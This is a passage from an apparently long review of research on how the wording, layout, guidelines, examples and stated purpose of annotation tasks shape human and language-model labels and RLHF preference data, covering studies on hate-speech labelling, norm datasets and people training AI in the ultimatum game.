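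A simple decision rule makes the idea more precise. Let q be an annotator's confidence that the skirt is short, F the cost of wrongly saying yes, and M the cost of wrongly saying no. Saying yes has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F, and saying no has an expected cost of q × M. Yes is therefore the better answer only when

q > F / (F + M)

If both mistakes seem equally bad, the annotator says yes whenever q is above one half. If a false accusation seems twice as bad as a missed violation, q has to be above two thirds. An annotator who is 60% sure would then say that the skirt is short but doesn't break the rule, and the two answers would be consistent.

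This account correctly predicts that direct judgments will be more lenient and that most of the difference will be on borderline items. It fits less well with the differences between settings. The gap was much larger for meals than for clothing or comments, even though finding fault with an outfit or a comment counts against a particular person and finding too much sugar in a school lunch does not. This is not decisive, because the meals may have been more ambiguous. In MIT News' *Study* (2023), Balagopalan said that the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens".

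A rival explanation, from research on how people interpret rules, is that they consider a rule's purpose as well as what it forbids. In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) told 272 volunteers about a restaurant that banned dogs because one had annoyed its customers. For cases such as a quiet dog in a purse, a stuffed dog, and a dog in a pig costume, the volunteers said whether the thing was a dog, whether it bothered other customers, and whether its owner broke the rule. Both the ban's wording and its purpose affected whether volunteers thought the rule was broken, but the wording had more influence.

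Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, found that a rule's purpose affects whether people think the rule was broken mainly when they approve of that purpose. In one of their six experiments, 127 law students considered rules with either a good or a bad purpose. A speed limit, for example, was meant either to make roads safer or to let a king amuse himself at his subjects' expense. The students' agreement that an action broke the rule rose by 2 points on a seven-point scale when the action defeated a good purpose, but by only 0.35 points, which could be chance, when it defeated a bad one. Their moral disapproval of the action accounted for the gap between the two increases.

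An annotator who thinks about a rule's purpose might excuse a plate with a few chips on it because the meal is healthy overall. The same annotator could also judge a meal more harshly than the text requires, if it satisfied every item on the list but was still plainly unhealthy. Giving the benefit of the doubt only makes annotators more lenient. It is hard to separate the two explanations using Balagopalan and colleagues' data, because they picked items that arguably had a forbidden feature, and few of those would comply with the text but defeat its purpose. Their context condition is some evidence against the purpose explanation, since telling annotators that school meals should be "healthy and wholesome" barely changed the factual labels. But people may consider a rule's purpose only when someone asks them for a verdict.

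The explanations suggest different ways to change annotators' labels. If annotators are protecting people from harm, a developer could tell them what will happen to an offender. If they are thinking about the rule's purpose, the stated reason for the rule would matter more. Flanagan and colleagues also found that people strayed further from a rule's literal text under time pressure, which suggests that annotators who hurry may rely more on their own moral views than the guideline's author expects.

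### Language models as the judges

No direct replication with new human annotators seems to have appeared by late 2026. In 2023 the team told MIT News that it wanted to repeat the experiment with experts such as doctors and lawyers, and to test whether fine-tuning on a small number of direct judgments would correct a model trained on factual labels. Most newer work studies language models, which now do much of the labelling.

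The nearest equivalent is *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on 697 scenarios. Each scenario described two people with identical qualifications but different backgrounds, such as a white man and a Black woman applying for a job. One prompt asked which person was *likely* to do better, and the other asked who *should*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the two people equally 55 percentage points more often under "should" than under "likely", and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 52 points more often. GPT-5.5 treated them equally 14 points less often under "should".

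So asking a factual rather than a normative question can change one model's labels a lot and another's only a little, and a developer who used AI annotators would get different labels depending on the model it chose. In a simplified version of the prompts, removing even one word could change a model's score by up to 46 points, although no model's average changed sign. Asking what is "likely" also calls for a prediction about an unfair world, unlike asking whether a skirt is short, so the experiment doesn't show whether models share people's leniency about borderline violations.

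Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, addressed that question more directly by testing models on rules like the restaurant's dog ban. In an updated version covering 13 models, the models' verdicts depended on both the text and the purpose of a rule, much as people's did. The same was true for cases the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended, so the models were not just repeating published answers. If people's leniency comes from thinking about purposes, language models may well have learned it.

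Other evidence suggests that models are stricter than people even when the question asks for a judgment. In *The Culture Within* (2026), human annotators and two AI judges decided whether chatbot replies fitted a documented social norm. The people accepted 59% of the replies and the AI judges about 49%. When the AI judges disagreed with the people, one was stricter in 13 of 15 cases and the other in 12 of 14. The pattern is consistent, but the sample is very small. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that all the open models it tested overestimated how wrong people would consider various situations, while the closed models, except Claude, came close to human ratings. A developer who replaced human annotators with AI ones might therefore get harsher labels even if the guideline stayed the same. Rewording might help, since *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) reports that models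 match people's judgments better when researchers ask better questions.

Balagopalan and colleagues conclude more broadly that developers can't reconstruct a judgment from separate factual answers. Research on AI judges gives this mixed support. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared judges that checked an answer's claims one by one with judges that gave an overall verdict on whether a source supported it. On one set of questions, the overall verdicts were more accurate for all four models, by 7 to 16 points. But *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) used AI judges to score answers during training and got better results from checklists. One model trained with a checklist followed instructions correctly 84.2% of the time, 3.4 points more than when trained with overall verdicts. Neither experiment involved moral rules. Checklists probably work best when each item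 has a clear answer, such as whether a response uses fewer than 100 words. Whether something is "obscene" or "aggressive" seldom has a clear answer.

### Datasets that chose different questions

Researchers who build datasets of moral and social norms have to make the same choice. For *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), paid workers read one-sentence situations, many of them from online forums where people confess or ask whether they behaved badly. The workers wrote one to five "rules of thumb" for each situation, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." Their instructions were to explain the basics of social norms as they would to a five-year-old, and every rule had to combine an action with a judgment of it. They produced 292,000 rules about 104,000 situations.

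Forbes and colleagues call these rules descriptive because they record what people think without endorsing it. But the researchers asked workers for judgments suitable for a small child. People teaching a five-year-old tend to leave out exceptions, so this instruction may well have led the workers to write simpler and firmer rules than they would have written for an adult.

Workers then answered follow-up questions about each rule, including how many people would probably agree with it, whether the action was legal, and how much social pressure people feel to do it or avoid it. The question about agreement asks for a fact about other people, but it did not produce consistent answers. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) examined 400 rules, each rated by 50 workers. The workers' answers scored −0.03 on a scale where 0 means no more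 agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. They also note that a single annotator labelled most of the other rules and that all the annotators lived in the United States.

*NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) encouraged workers to describe social life as anyone could observe it, and deliberately avoided asking for moral judgments. It gave workers a behaviour and a place, such as spitting at a dentist's office, and asked for circumstances in which the behaviour would be "expected", "okay" or "unexpected". For example, a patient may spit during treatment but not while checking in, and a dentist shouldn't spit at all. The dataset contains about 155,000 such norms.

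Asking about circumstances produced exceptions that a request for general rules tends to miss. Ziems and colleagues point to Delphi, an earlier system for moral verdicts whose training data included Social Chemistry. Delphi labelled yelling and asking about someone's sex life as inappropriate. NormBank includes settings where each is acceptable, such as yelling on a roller coaster and asking about someone's sex life at a medical check-up. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, because Delphi was trained on several datasets and the two projects used different situations and workers.

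NormBank's labels have a different weakness, because they mix judgments about what people should do with facts about what they usually do. "Expected" covers both what duty requires and what is very likely to happen, while "unexpected" covers anything forbidden, taboo or very rare. Under these definitions, wearing a ball gown to the supermarket and stealing from it could both be "unexpected", and a model trained only on these labels couldn't learn which one people condemn. Social Chemistry, by contrast, records moral judgment, legality and social pressure separately.

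## Labelling experiments: definitions, examples and the order of questions

Developers can change annotators' answers without changing the question, by splitting a task over two screens, adding a definition, describing the person who wrote the text, or showing a few example answers. Experiments on each of these choices show that some affect the answers more than the exact wording of the question does.

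### One task in five layouts

For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked 917 Americans whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. All annotators first read the same definitions and examples. The researchers then randomly assigned each annotator to one of five layouts. Each of the 3,000 tweets received labels from three annotators per layout.

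| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

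Both rates varied by about 7 percentage points, although the definitions never changed. This is about the same size as the gap between factual questions and direct judgments about a rule for forum comments in the previous section. So researchers can't attribute a gap of a few points to the wording if their experiment also changed the layout.

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Some annotators may have ticked the first box that fitted and moved on. Others may have treated the two categories as alternatives because they saw them side by side. Kern and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations, and wrote that they should have included a version with the boxes in the opposite order. In the last two layouts, annotators reported less of whichever category they looked for on their second pass through the tweets, perhaps because they were tired or bored.

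The experiment followed *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), which had found a larger effect of order. In that study, annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate-speech question came first, compared with 39.3% when it came second. The rate for offensive language was 33.8% when that question came first and 35.4% when it came second, which doesn't fit Kern and colleagues' description of this effect as the mirror image of the one on hate speech. In their own experiment, moving the hate-speech question from first to second place also lowered the rate, but by less than 2 points.

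The order of the items may also matter. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an annotator who, after scoring several very subjective texts in a row, tended to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores. This is one person's impression, but the paper cites similar effects in the labelling of emotion, product reviews and hate speech.

### What the layouts did to the trained models

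Kern and colleagues used the labels from each layout to fine-tune a separate copy of BERT, an older language model that researchers often use to classify text. They repeated the training ten times and averaged the results. When they tested the models on labels from all five layouts together, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative cases) ranged from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech. The single-screen labels produced the least accurate model for offensive language.

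A model trained on one layout's labels did not predict that layout's labels best, which it should have done if each layout had given annotators a different idea of hate speech. Performance depended more on which layout supplied the test labels. This suggests that the layouts mostly changed how readily annotators said yes, or how carefully they worked, and had less effect on which tweets they considered worse than others.

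The models also agreed with one another more than the annotators did. For hate speech, the researchers took the majority label for each tweet under each layout and compared the layouts using Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha was between 0.48 and 0.60 for the labels and between 0.75 and 0.84 for the models' predictions. A majority of three labels can easily change by chance, and training on thousands of tweets averages out much of that variation. Comparing the labels alone would therefore overstate how much a layout changes a model.

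### Guidelines that invite opinions and guidelines that impose one

A developer who uses a loaded word such as "hateful" has to decide whose understanding of it should count. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. *Descriptive* guidelines encourage annotators to apply their own views, so the labels work like a detailed opinion survey. A researcher who studies beliefs about hate speech needs guidelines of this kind. *Prescriptive* guidelines spell out one view and tell annotators to apply it, so that a model can learn to apply it consistently, which is what a social media company needs to enforce its own rules.

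To illustrate the difference, the researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
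| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa adjusts for the agreement that chance would produce. In the descriptive group, people who chose at random but used each label as often as the group did would have agreed about 67% of the time. The actual agreement of 74% is only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The control group is the most relevant to data solicitations. Its members were given an objective-sounding question and a definition, yet they agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal feelings. Disagreement within each group also fell on much the same posts. Röttger and colleagues conclude that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own opinions. Developers who define "harmful" in a sentence or two are therefore probably collecting opinions, even if they ask annotators to apply a standard.

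Detailed guidelines can increase agreement without making the group as a whole much stricter or more lenient. The agreement figures and kappas imply that the less common label made up about 20% of labels in the descriptive and control groups and 17% in the prescriptive group. The guidelines could still have reversed the majority's verdict on particular posts, and such a reversal would affect a chatbot more than the increase in agreement. RLHF can turn a clear majority among annotators into near-certainty, so raising a majority from 85% to 97% might change the model's answers very little, but turning it into a minority could reverse them.

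The experiment had no group with long descriptive guidelines, so it doesn't show whether any careful introduction to the topic would increase agreement. It also measured only agreement, which can be high even when 20 people all follow the same bad rule.

### Telling annotators about the writer

Information about who wrote a text can change how annotators label it, even if the question and definition stay the same. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied this using tweets in African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans and some other people. It first showed that annotators of two widely used datasets had labelled tweets in the dialect offensive or abusive more often than other tweets. A classifier trained on one of these datasets flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of the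 inoffensive tweets in English more typical of white Americans.

The researchers then collected new labels for 1,351 tweets from workers on Mechanical Turk. One group saw only the tweets. A second group also saw each tweet's probable dialect, and a third saw the tweets with the author's probable race. A model had inferred both from the words in the tweet. The table shows the share of tweets in African American English that workers called offensive, excluding "maybe" answers.

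| Information shown | Offensive "to you" | Offensive "to anyone" |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Probable dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Probable race of author | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered ratings of offensiveness to anyone, but only information about race significantly lowered ratings of offensiveness to the worker. The difference between the two questions was even larger. Workers who saw only the tweet said yes 16 percentage points more often when asked about "anyone" than about themselves. The questions differ, so both answers can be correct. But when the wording is just "Is this offensive?", annotators have to decide which question they are answering.

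Sap and colleagues call the added information "priming", but it did more than remind workers of something they already knew. The instructions for both groups also stated that certain words are "usually less toxic when used by a minority" and named some of them. The instructions for the race group included worked examples in which a Black author's use of such a word counted as harmless. Workers may simply have followed these instructions. The experiment therefore shows that a guideline with this content lowers the ratings, but it is weaker evidence of what a bare mention of dialect would do. The researchers also caution that about three-quarters of the workers were white and that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. They did not train a model on the new labels.

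*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, takes the result as evidence that part of the bias comes from annotation rather than from the tweets. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to see tweets in the dialect as racist, but annotators' race made no difference to how they rated these tweets. An invitation that attracted people with such beliefs could therefore raise the ratings through a selection effect, and a note about dialect could lower them through a response effect.

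Reminding annotators of their own experience can also raise their ratings of harm. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) recruited 104 people to rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful). Before rating, 60 of them discussed their own experience of the topic with a chatbot, which then wrote a short first-person account for them to consult as they worked. Their average rating was 3.12, compared with 2.78 for the others, and they rated 17.3% of posts "clearly harmful", compared with 9.5% for the others. They also agreed with one another less than the others did.

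Participants may have taken the chatbot conversation as a hint that the researchers hoped to hear about harm. Munir and colleagues consider the lower agreement their main evidence against this, because a hint should have pushed everyone towards the same answer. That argument isn't conclusive, because agreement would also have fallen if only some participants had taken the hint and their ratings had moved away from the others'. The researchers had also selected posts that people with different backgrounds would probably read differently, so the effect on ordinary posts would be smaller. Still, the two experiments suggest that the content of background information determines whether it makes annotators stricter or more lenient.

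### Examples that contributors copy

Many instructions include examples, which may influence contributors more than the task description does. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined the instructions for 14 datasets that test how well models understand language. Most of these datasets consist of questions written by paid workers. For each dataset, they identified the most common phrase in the example questions and counted how often it appeared in the workers' questions. On average, the phrase or a close variant appeared in 73% of the examples and about 61% of the finished data.

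In DROP, a dataset meant to test reasoning with numbers, seven of the ten sample questions began with "How many" followed by "field goals", "years", "yards", "points" or "touchdowns", and 62.5% of the dataset follows the same pattern. Numerical reasoning covers far more than such questions, so the workers seem to have used the samples as a template. In Quoref, a dataset about working out what a word refers to, about 36% of the sample questions asked for a name in a similar way, compared with between 57% and 60% of the workers' questions.

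These figures alone don't show that workers copied the samples, because "what is" and "which are" are common ways to start a question, and the dataset's creators may have chosen samples typical of the task. Parmar and colleagues therefore asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the datasets, with and without the samples. With samples, 68% of the questions for a dataset about time contained "how long", compared with 38% without them. For Quoref, 32% of the questions used "What is the name" with samples and 8% without. Ten students is a small group, but the differences are large. Some of the pattern still seems to come from the task itself, since "how long" was common even without samples.

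The effect on models depended on how varied the training data was. A model trained only on DROP questions that followed the pattern scored 75.7 out of 100 on similar questions and 31.8 on the rest. The same kind of model trained on the full dataset scored 76.0 and 78.9, so the gap disappeared. Across the seven datasets tested, small models trained on the full data scored about 7% lower on questions outside the pattern, and larger models scored about 3% lower. A contributor's habit therefore does the most damage when nearly all the training data reflects it. This is consistent with the first section's calculation that other data can dilute the effect of a loaded request.

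Parmar and colleagues studied phrases and did not test whether contributors also copy the topic and attitude of sample answers, though this seems likely. If contributors do, a call for "politically incorrect" facts that gave three examples about immigration would bring in many more about immigration, and the developer might mistake immigration for the public's main interest.

Two other experiments compared the influence of examples with that of descriptions. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, asked workers to mark the words in a text that supported a given answer. Changing a vague instruction, for example from words that "support" the answer to words that are "critical for predicting" it, had no consistent effect, but changing the sample annotations did. Workers who saw long passages marked in the samples marked more words than those who saw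 only a few key words marked, though the samples did not make workers agree more. A more precise instruction also had an effect. Workers marked the fewest words of all when told to mark a word only if removing it would make them less confident of the answer.

In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test in which 864 annotators outlined medical instruments in 14,040 surgical images. Longer written instructions, with counterexamples and unusual cases, were no better than short ones. Adding pictures to the long instructions reduced severe errors at all five companies that supplied the annotators, typically by about a third.

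This seems to conflict with Röttger and colleagues' finding that detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, but the results may differ because the annotators lacked different kinds of information. Most people can recognise a metal instrument without a long description, and a picture helps them with a confusing case. But nobody can tell from a post alone whether a particular company counts an insult against a football team as hate speech, so the company has to decide and tell them. For loaded criteria, the decisions in a long guideline probably matter much more than its length.

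### Detailed or open guidelines

The main argument for detailed guidelines is consistency. They give a developer some control over what a model learns, and they make disagreement between annotators a useful warning of a mistake or an unclear guideline. Röttger and colleagues add that detailed guidelines make a developer accountable. Outsiders who see a rule on which insults count as hateful can object to it, but nobody can review the standards annotators apply when they are asked only for "hateful" posts. This benefit depends on publishing the guidelines, which is not the norm even in some scientific fields. Rädsch and colleagues found that 76% of recent competitions run through the leading medical imaging society reported no labelling instructions, although the society's reporting guideline called for them.

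Someone still has to choose the view that a detailed guideline imposes, and the people it affects may have no say. AI companies have had to make this choice in their guidelines on "helpful" and "harmless" answers. Detailed guidelines are also hard to write, because none covers every case. Röttger and colleagues cite 300 pages of rules for Facebook's moderators and note that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Annotators fill the gaps with their own judgment, so a prescriptive dataset still contains some opinion.

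Open guidelines preserve disagreement between annotators that detailed guidelines remove. If Black and white annotators read a phrase differently, or if a third of people find an answer insulting that the rest find funny, the individual labels will show it. A developer can then train a model to predict the spread of opinion or the view of a particular group. This works only if the developer keeps the individual labels, because a majority vote discards the minority opinions that open guidelines were meant to collect.

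It also requires many suitable people. Fairly representing opinion on a single post may take dozens or hundreds of annotators from the relevant population, and most datasets use only a few. Even with enough annotators, disagreement is ambiguous, because it may reflect a different view or a misreading of the post. Munir and colleagues argue that open guidelines alone are not enough, because annotators who work quickly through a list may never think about their own experience. On this view, the conversation with the chatbot revealed opinions that an ordinary labelling task would have missed.

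Under an open guideline, the label depends on who does the labelling, so a skewed pool of contributors skews the data directly. A detailed guideline makes the label depend less on the annotators and more on its author's beliefs. Developers who recruit through a public call with loaded wording therefore have more reason to write detailed rules than those who recruit a representative sample. The worst combination is a loaded word with a short definition and a self-selected group of contributors, because the developer then controls neither the standard nor who applies it.

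### How much comes from annotators, items and guidelines

Several recent studies try to measure where differences between labels come from. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from survey research and psychology. In its simplest form, each label is a sum:

label = true value for the item + difficulty of the item + annotator's usual tendency + noise of the moment

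The third term covers, for example, a person who is always strict, and the last covers fatigue or distraction. A fuller version adds the relation between a particular annotator and an item, as when a joke offends one person but not another. Chew and colleagues found evidence of all these sources in one dataset where annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another.

The share of variation in ratings that comes from each source differs widely between tasks. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated how well emojis chosen by AI systems suited 290 sentences. Differences between annotators accounted for 29% of the random variation, the combination of annotator and item for 23%, and the difficulty of the item for only 7%. Most of the rest was unexplained. Removing one annotator could change which system came first. A reliable ranking would have needed 27 annotators,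 and with only three, no number of extra sentences would have been enough. The estimate of how much annotators differ is rough because it comes from three people, but the same problem applies to any small panel that rates matters of taste.

Age and gender explain much less of the variation in annotators' ratings than individual differences do. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four large datasets of harmful language, allowing for some annotators being generally stricter and some items generally worse. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no annotator characteristic, such as politics or education, had a clear effect by itself after this adjustment. Features of the text mattered more, especially slurs and other hateful words. Some characteristics mattered in combination with the text. In one dataset, for example, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings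 more than younger annotators'. The patterns differed considerably between datasets, so a developer can't assume that findings about one set of annotators will hold for another.

None of these three analyses can show how much the guideline matters. If every annotator worked from a guideline that made them 10% more likely to call a post harmful, the effect would be present in all the labels, and the sum above would count it as part of the true value. Maurer and colleagues did compare datasets with different guidelines, but the posts and annotators also differed. To measure the effect of a guideline, researchers need to give different guidelines to similar people labelling the same items, as Röttger and colleagues did.

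The same applies when AI systems do the labelling. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers, 165 crowd workers and 13 language models all followed the same written rules. The recent models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, and disagreed mostly about texts that also divided the researchers. When the researchers clarified a vague set of rules, agreement rose among the people and between the people and the models.

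They suggest having several models label the same texts before the main work starts and using the disagreements to find unclear rules. This costs much less than a trial with human annotators. But they warn that a rule can be easy to apply and still measure the wrong thing. A guideline that defined "harmful" as containing any word from a fixed list would produce almost perfect agreement among people and models. A model trained on the labels would learn to avoid those words and miss any harm that didn't use them.

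## Feedback experiments: how the question and its stated purpose change people's preferences

In most of the labelling experiments, annotators decided whether a text or picture fitted a category. RLHF annotators usually answer a looser question about which of two responses they prefer. People's stated preferences, like labels, change with the wording of the question and with what they believe their answers are for, and some answers may not express a preference at all.

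### Two ways to judge the same route

An algorithm that learns from people's comparisons needs an assumption about how people make them, called a preference model. Researchers usually look for the model that describes people best. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make people fit the model.

Their participants compared pairs of short routes that a delivery vehicle took across a grid. They all first learned that each move subtracts 1 point from the score, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. In an invented example, the vehicle starts five moves from the goal. One route takes three moves towards the goal, while the other takes three moves away from it and collects two coins.

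| Route | Points during the route (partial return) | Most points still available afterwards | Best possible total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −3 | 48 | 45 | 0 |
| Away from it, with two coins | −1 | 42 | 41 | 4 |

*Partial return* is the number of points the vehicle earns on the route itself. *Regret* is the number of points its decisions waste, which is the best total available at the start (45) minus the best total still possible after the route. The coin route has the higher partial return, but the direct route has the lower regret. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who judges by partial return will prefer the coin route 88% of the time, and someone who judges by regret only 2%.

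This matters when the algorithm assumes one measure and people use the other. If most people choose the direct route because it shows better driving, an algorithm that assumes partial return will infer that those three moves earned more points than the other three, and it may then learn that coins are bad.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of changing how people judged routes. They first showed people each route's partial return or regret, without telling them to use it. With about 40 people per group, each display moved preferences significantly towards the measure it showed. Developers could not do this in practice, because calculating the numbers requires the values the training is meant to discover.

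They then taught people to calculate one of the measures and had them practise with feedback. This also worked for both measures, with ten people per group. When people then judged a different game with different scoring, the lessons in partial return still had an effect, but the lessons in regret did not. The regret group reported more difficulty concentrating, and the researchers suspect that the calculation tired them. The regret lessons also had less room to change people's judgments, because untrained people already judged in a way that was closer to regret.

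### Changing only the question

The third method is the most relevant to data solicitations, because it changed only the question above each pair of routes. The researchers randomly assigned nine people to each version of the question.

| Aim | Question | Change in preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral comparison | "Which path do you prefer?" | |
| Encourage partial return | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Small but significant shift towards partial return |
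| Encourage regret | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Slight shift towards regret, not significant |

Since all the groups had learned the same scoring rules, a difference between them would be a response effect. The evidence for such an effect is weak because the statistical test compared individual answers rather than people. One or two participants with unusual habits could therefore have produced much of the shift.

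The researchers also tested what an algorithm would learn from the answers. They trained reward functions on many random subsets of each group's data and counted how often a vehicle following the learned function drove almost as well as possible. Both reworded questions produced good driving more often than the neutral question did, as long as the algorithm assumed the matching measure. The researchers judged this from graphs, without a significance test.

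The size of the change in people's answers did not reliably predict the change in what the algorithm learned. Teaching people about partial return affected their answers more than rewording the question did, yet the reward functions learned from those answers did worse than those learned from untrained people's answers. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the partial-return assumption, under which the answers may not identify a single set of values.

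A follow-up added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit, so that a good decision could turn out badly. Similarly, buying a lottery ticket is usually a mistake, although some tickets win. The researchers added the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people count where the vehicle ended up, including by luck. It had no significant effect in that direction, but significantly moved people towards judging the decisions instead. The question about "better decision-making", which the researchers had written to make people judge the decisions, had no significant effect. With ten people per group and several comparisons, these results could be due to chance. They still suggest that even specialists may not be able to predict a wording's effect without testing it.

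Annotators for chatbots mostly compare single answers, for which partial return and regret are usually equivalent. The distinction would matter more for AI agents that carry out long tasks. An annotator might reward a lucky guess when asked which agent got the better result, but not when asked which agent worked better.

### People who know they are training an AI

A solicitation usually states a purpose as well as a question, and the purpose can change people's choices too. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. People often reject offers that seem unfair, though someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

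*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), shows how the design works. They recruited 217 people online to respond to 24 proposals for dividing $10, each offering the participant between $1 and $6. Half of the proposals supposedly came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told a random half of the participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and told the rest nothing about training.

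Participants who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less. The gap was about 0.36 standard deviations, estimated from the study's t-statistic and sample sizes. These participants might have been rejecting low offers to get better ones for themselves later, so a second experiment with about 335 people added a group whose AI would face only other participants. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the people who expected to face the AI themselves. Compared with the control group, the gaps were 0.69 and 0.62 standard deviations, close to the gaps in narcissism and social dominance between volunteers for the prison study and the plain study, although here the same kind of people behaved differently.

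Acting on principle cost participants very little. They received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents, and only if that round was chosen. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might train an AI differently if more money were at stake. The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, as a reminder that an AI was learning from them. People who feel watched may stick more closely to social norms, and these two experiments can't separate the effect of feeling watched from the effect of wanting to improve the AI.

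The effect lasted after the training ended. In the 2024 paper, Treiman and colleagues invited people to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before continued to reject unfair offers more often, which the researchers interpret as a new habit. So if researchers test two wordings of a solicitation on the same people, answers to the second may still reflect the first. To account for this, they would need to vary the order or use separate groups.

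It is less clear why people behave this way. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a university news article about the experiments, Kool cautioned that the team had not asked participants about their motives. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) investigated further in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* This time the AI would learn to respond to proposals that participants, or other people, made in a later session. A calculating participant would accept low offers for the money, which would also teach the AI to accept them. Across three experiments, people still rejected unfair offers.

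The researchers conclude that people rely on intuition when they train AI, but they treat self-interest as the sign of careful thought. Someone who thought carefully and wanted AI systems to insist on fairness would also reject the low offers.

### When the algorithm affects other people

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) studied a similar question with a game in which nobody can punish anyone. Participants repeatedly chose how to divide money between themselves and an anonymous recipient, and their choices trained an algorithm that would make such decisions later. Telling some participants that the algorithm would affect the earnings of people in a future group made their choices more generous, with more equal splits, but only if the algorithm's later decisions could also harm the participants themselves.

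*Moral Decisions and the Externality of AI Usage*, a summary by SAFE, the Frankfurt research institute that issued the working paper, compares this with the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". Behind the veil, people don't know which position they will occupy, so they have a reason to choose rules that are fair to everyone.

This result seems to conflict with Treiman and colleagues' finding that people trained an AI just as firmly for strangers as for themselves, but the two games involve different sacrifices. Rejecting a stingy offer costs a few cents and punishes the person who made it, which many people would enjoy. Sharing money with a stranger doesn't bring that satisfaction. People may therefore be more willing to teach an AI to condemn bad behaviour than to teach it to be generous at their own expense.

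The number of other contributors also matters. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each person's choices affected the algorithm. When responsibility was shared more widely, people chose more selfishly, and the resulting algorithms favoured selfish decisions. Changes in what people stood to earn did not explain this.

Paid annotators almost always know they are training an AI, so these effects are probably present in ordinary preference data. Whether they count as a bias depends on what the data is for. A developer who wants to predict how people behave needs choices that people make without thinking about training an AI, but one who wants a chatbot to behave as people think it should may be better off with contributors who have that aim in mind.

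People who try to influence a model may have bad aims. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations. Users deliberately taught it to be racist and sexist, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. A public call that names the chatbot it will train gives people who want to change that chatbot a reason to reply, and perhaps to post what they want it to say rather than what they believe. It also makes each person one contributor among thousands, which the 2025 experiment suggests would weaken their sense of responsibility. No experiment has yet tested these conditions together on political opinions.

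### Answers with no settled preference behind them

The experiments so far assume that people have a preference that a question can distort. Ghafouri and colleagues question that assumption and distinguish three problems that look alike in a finished dataset.

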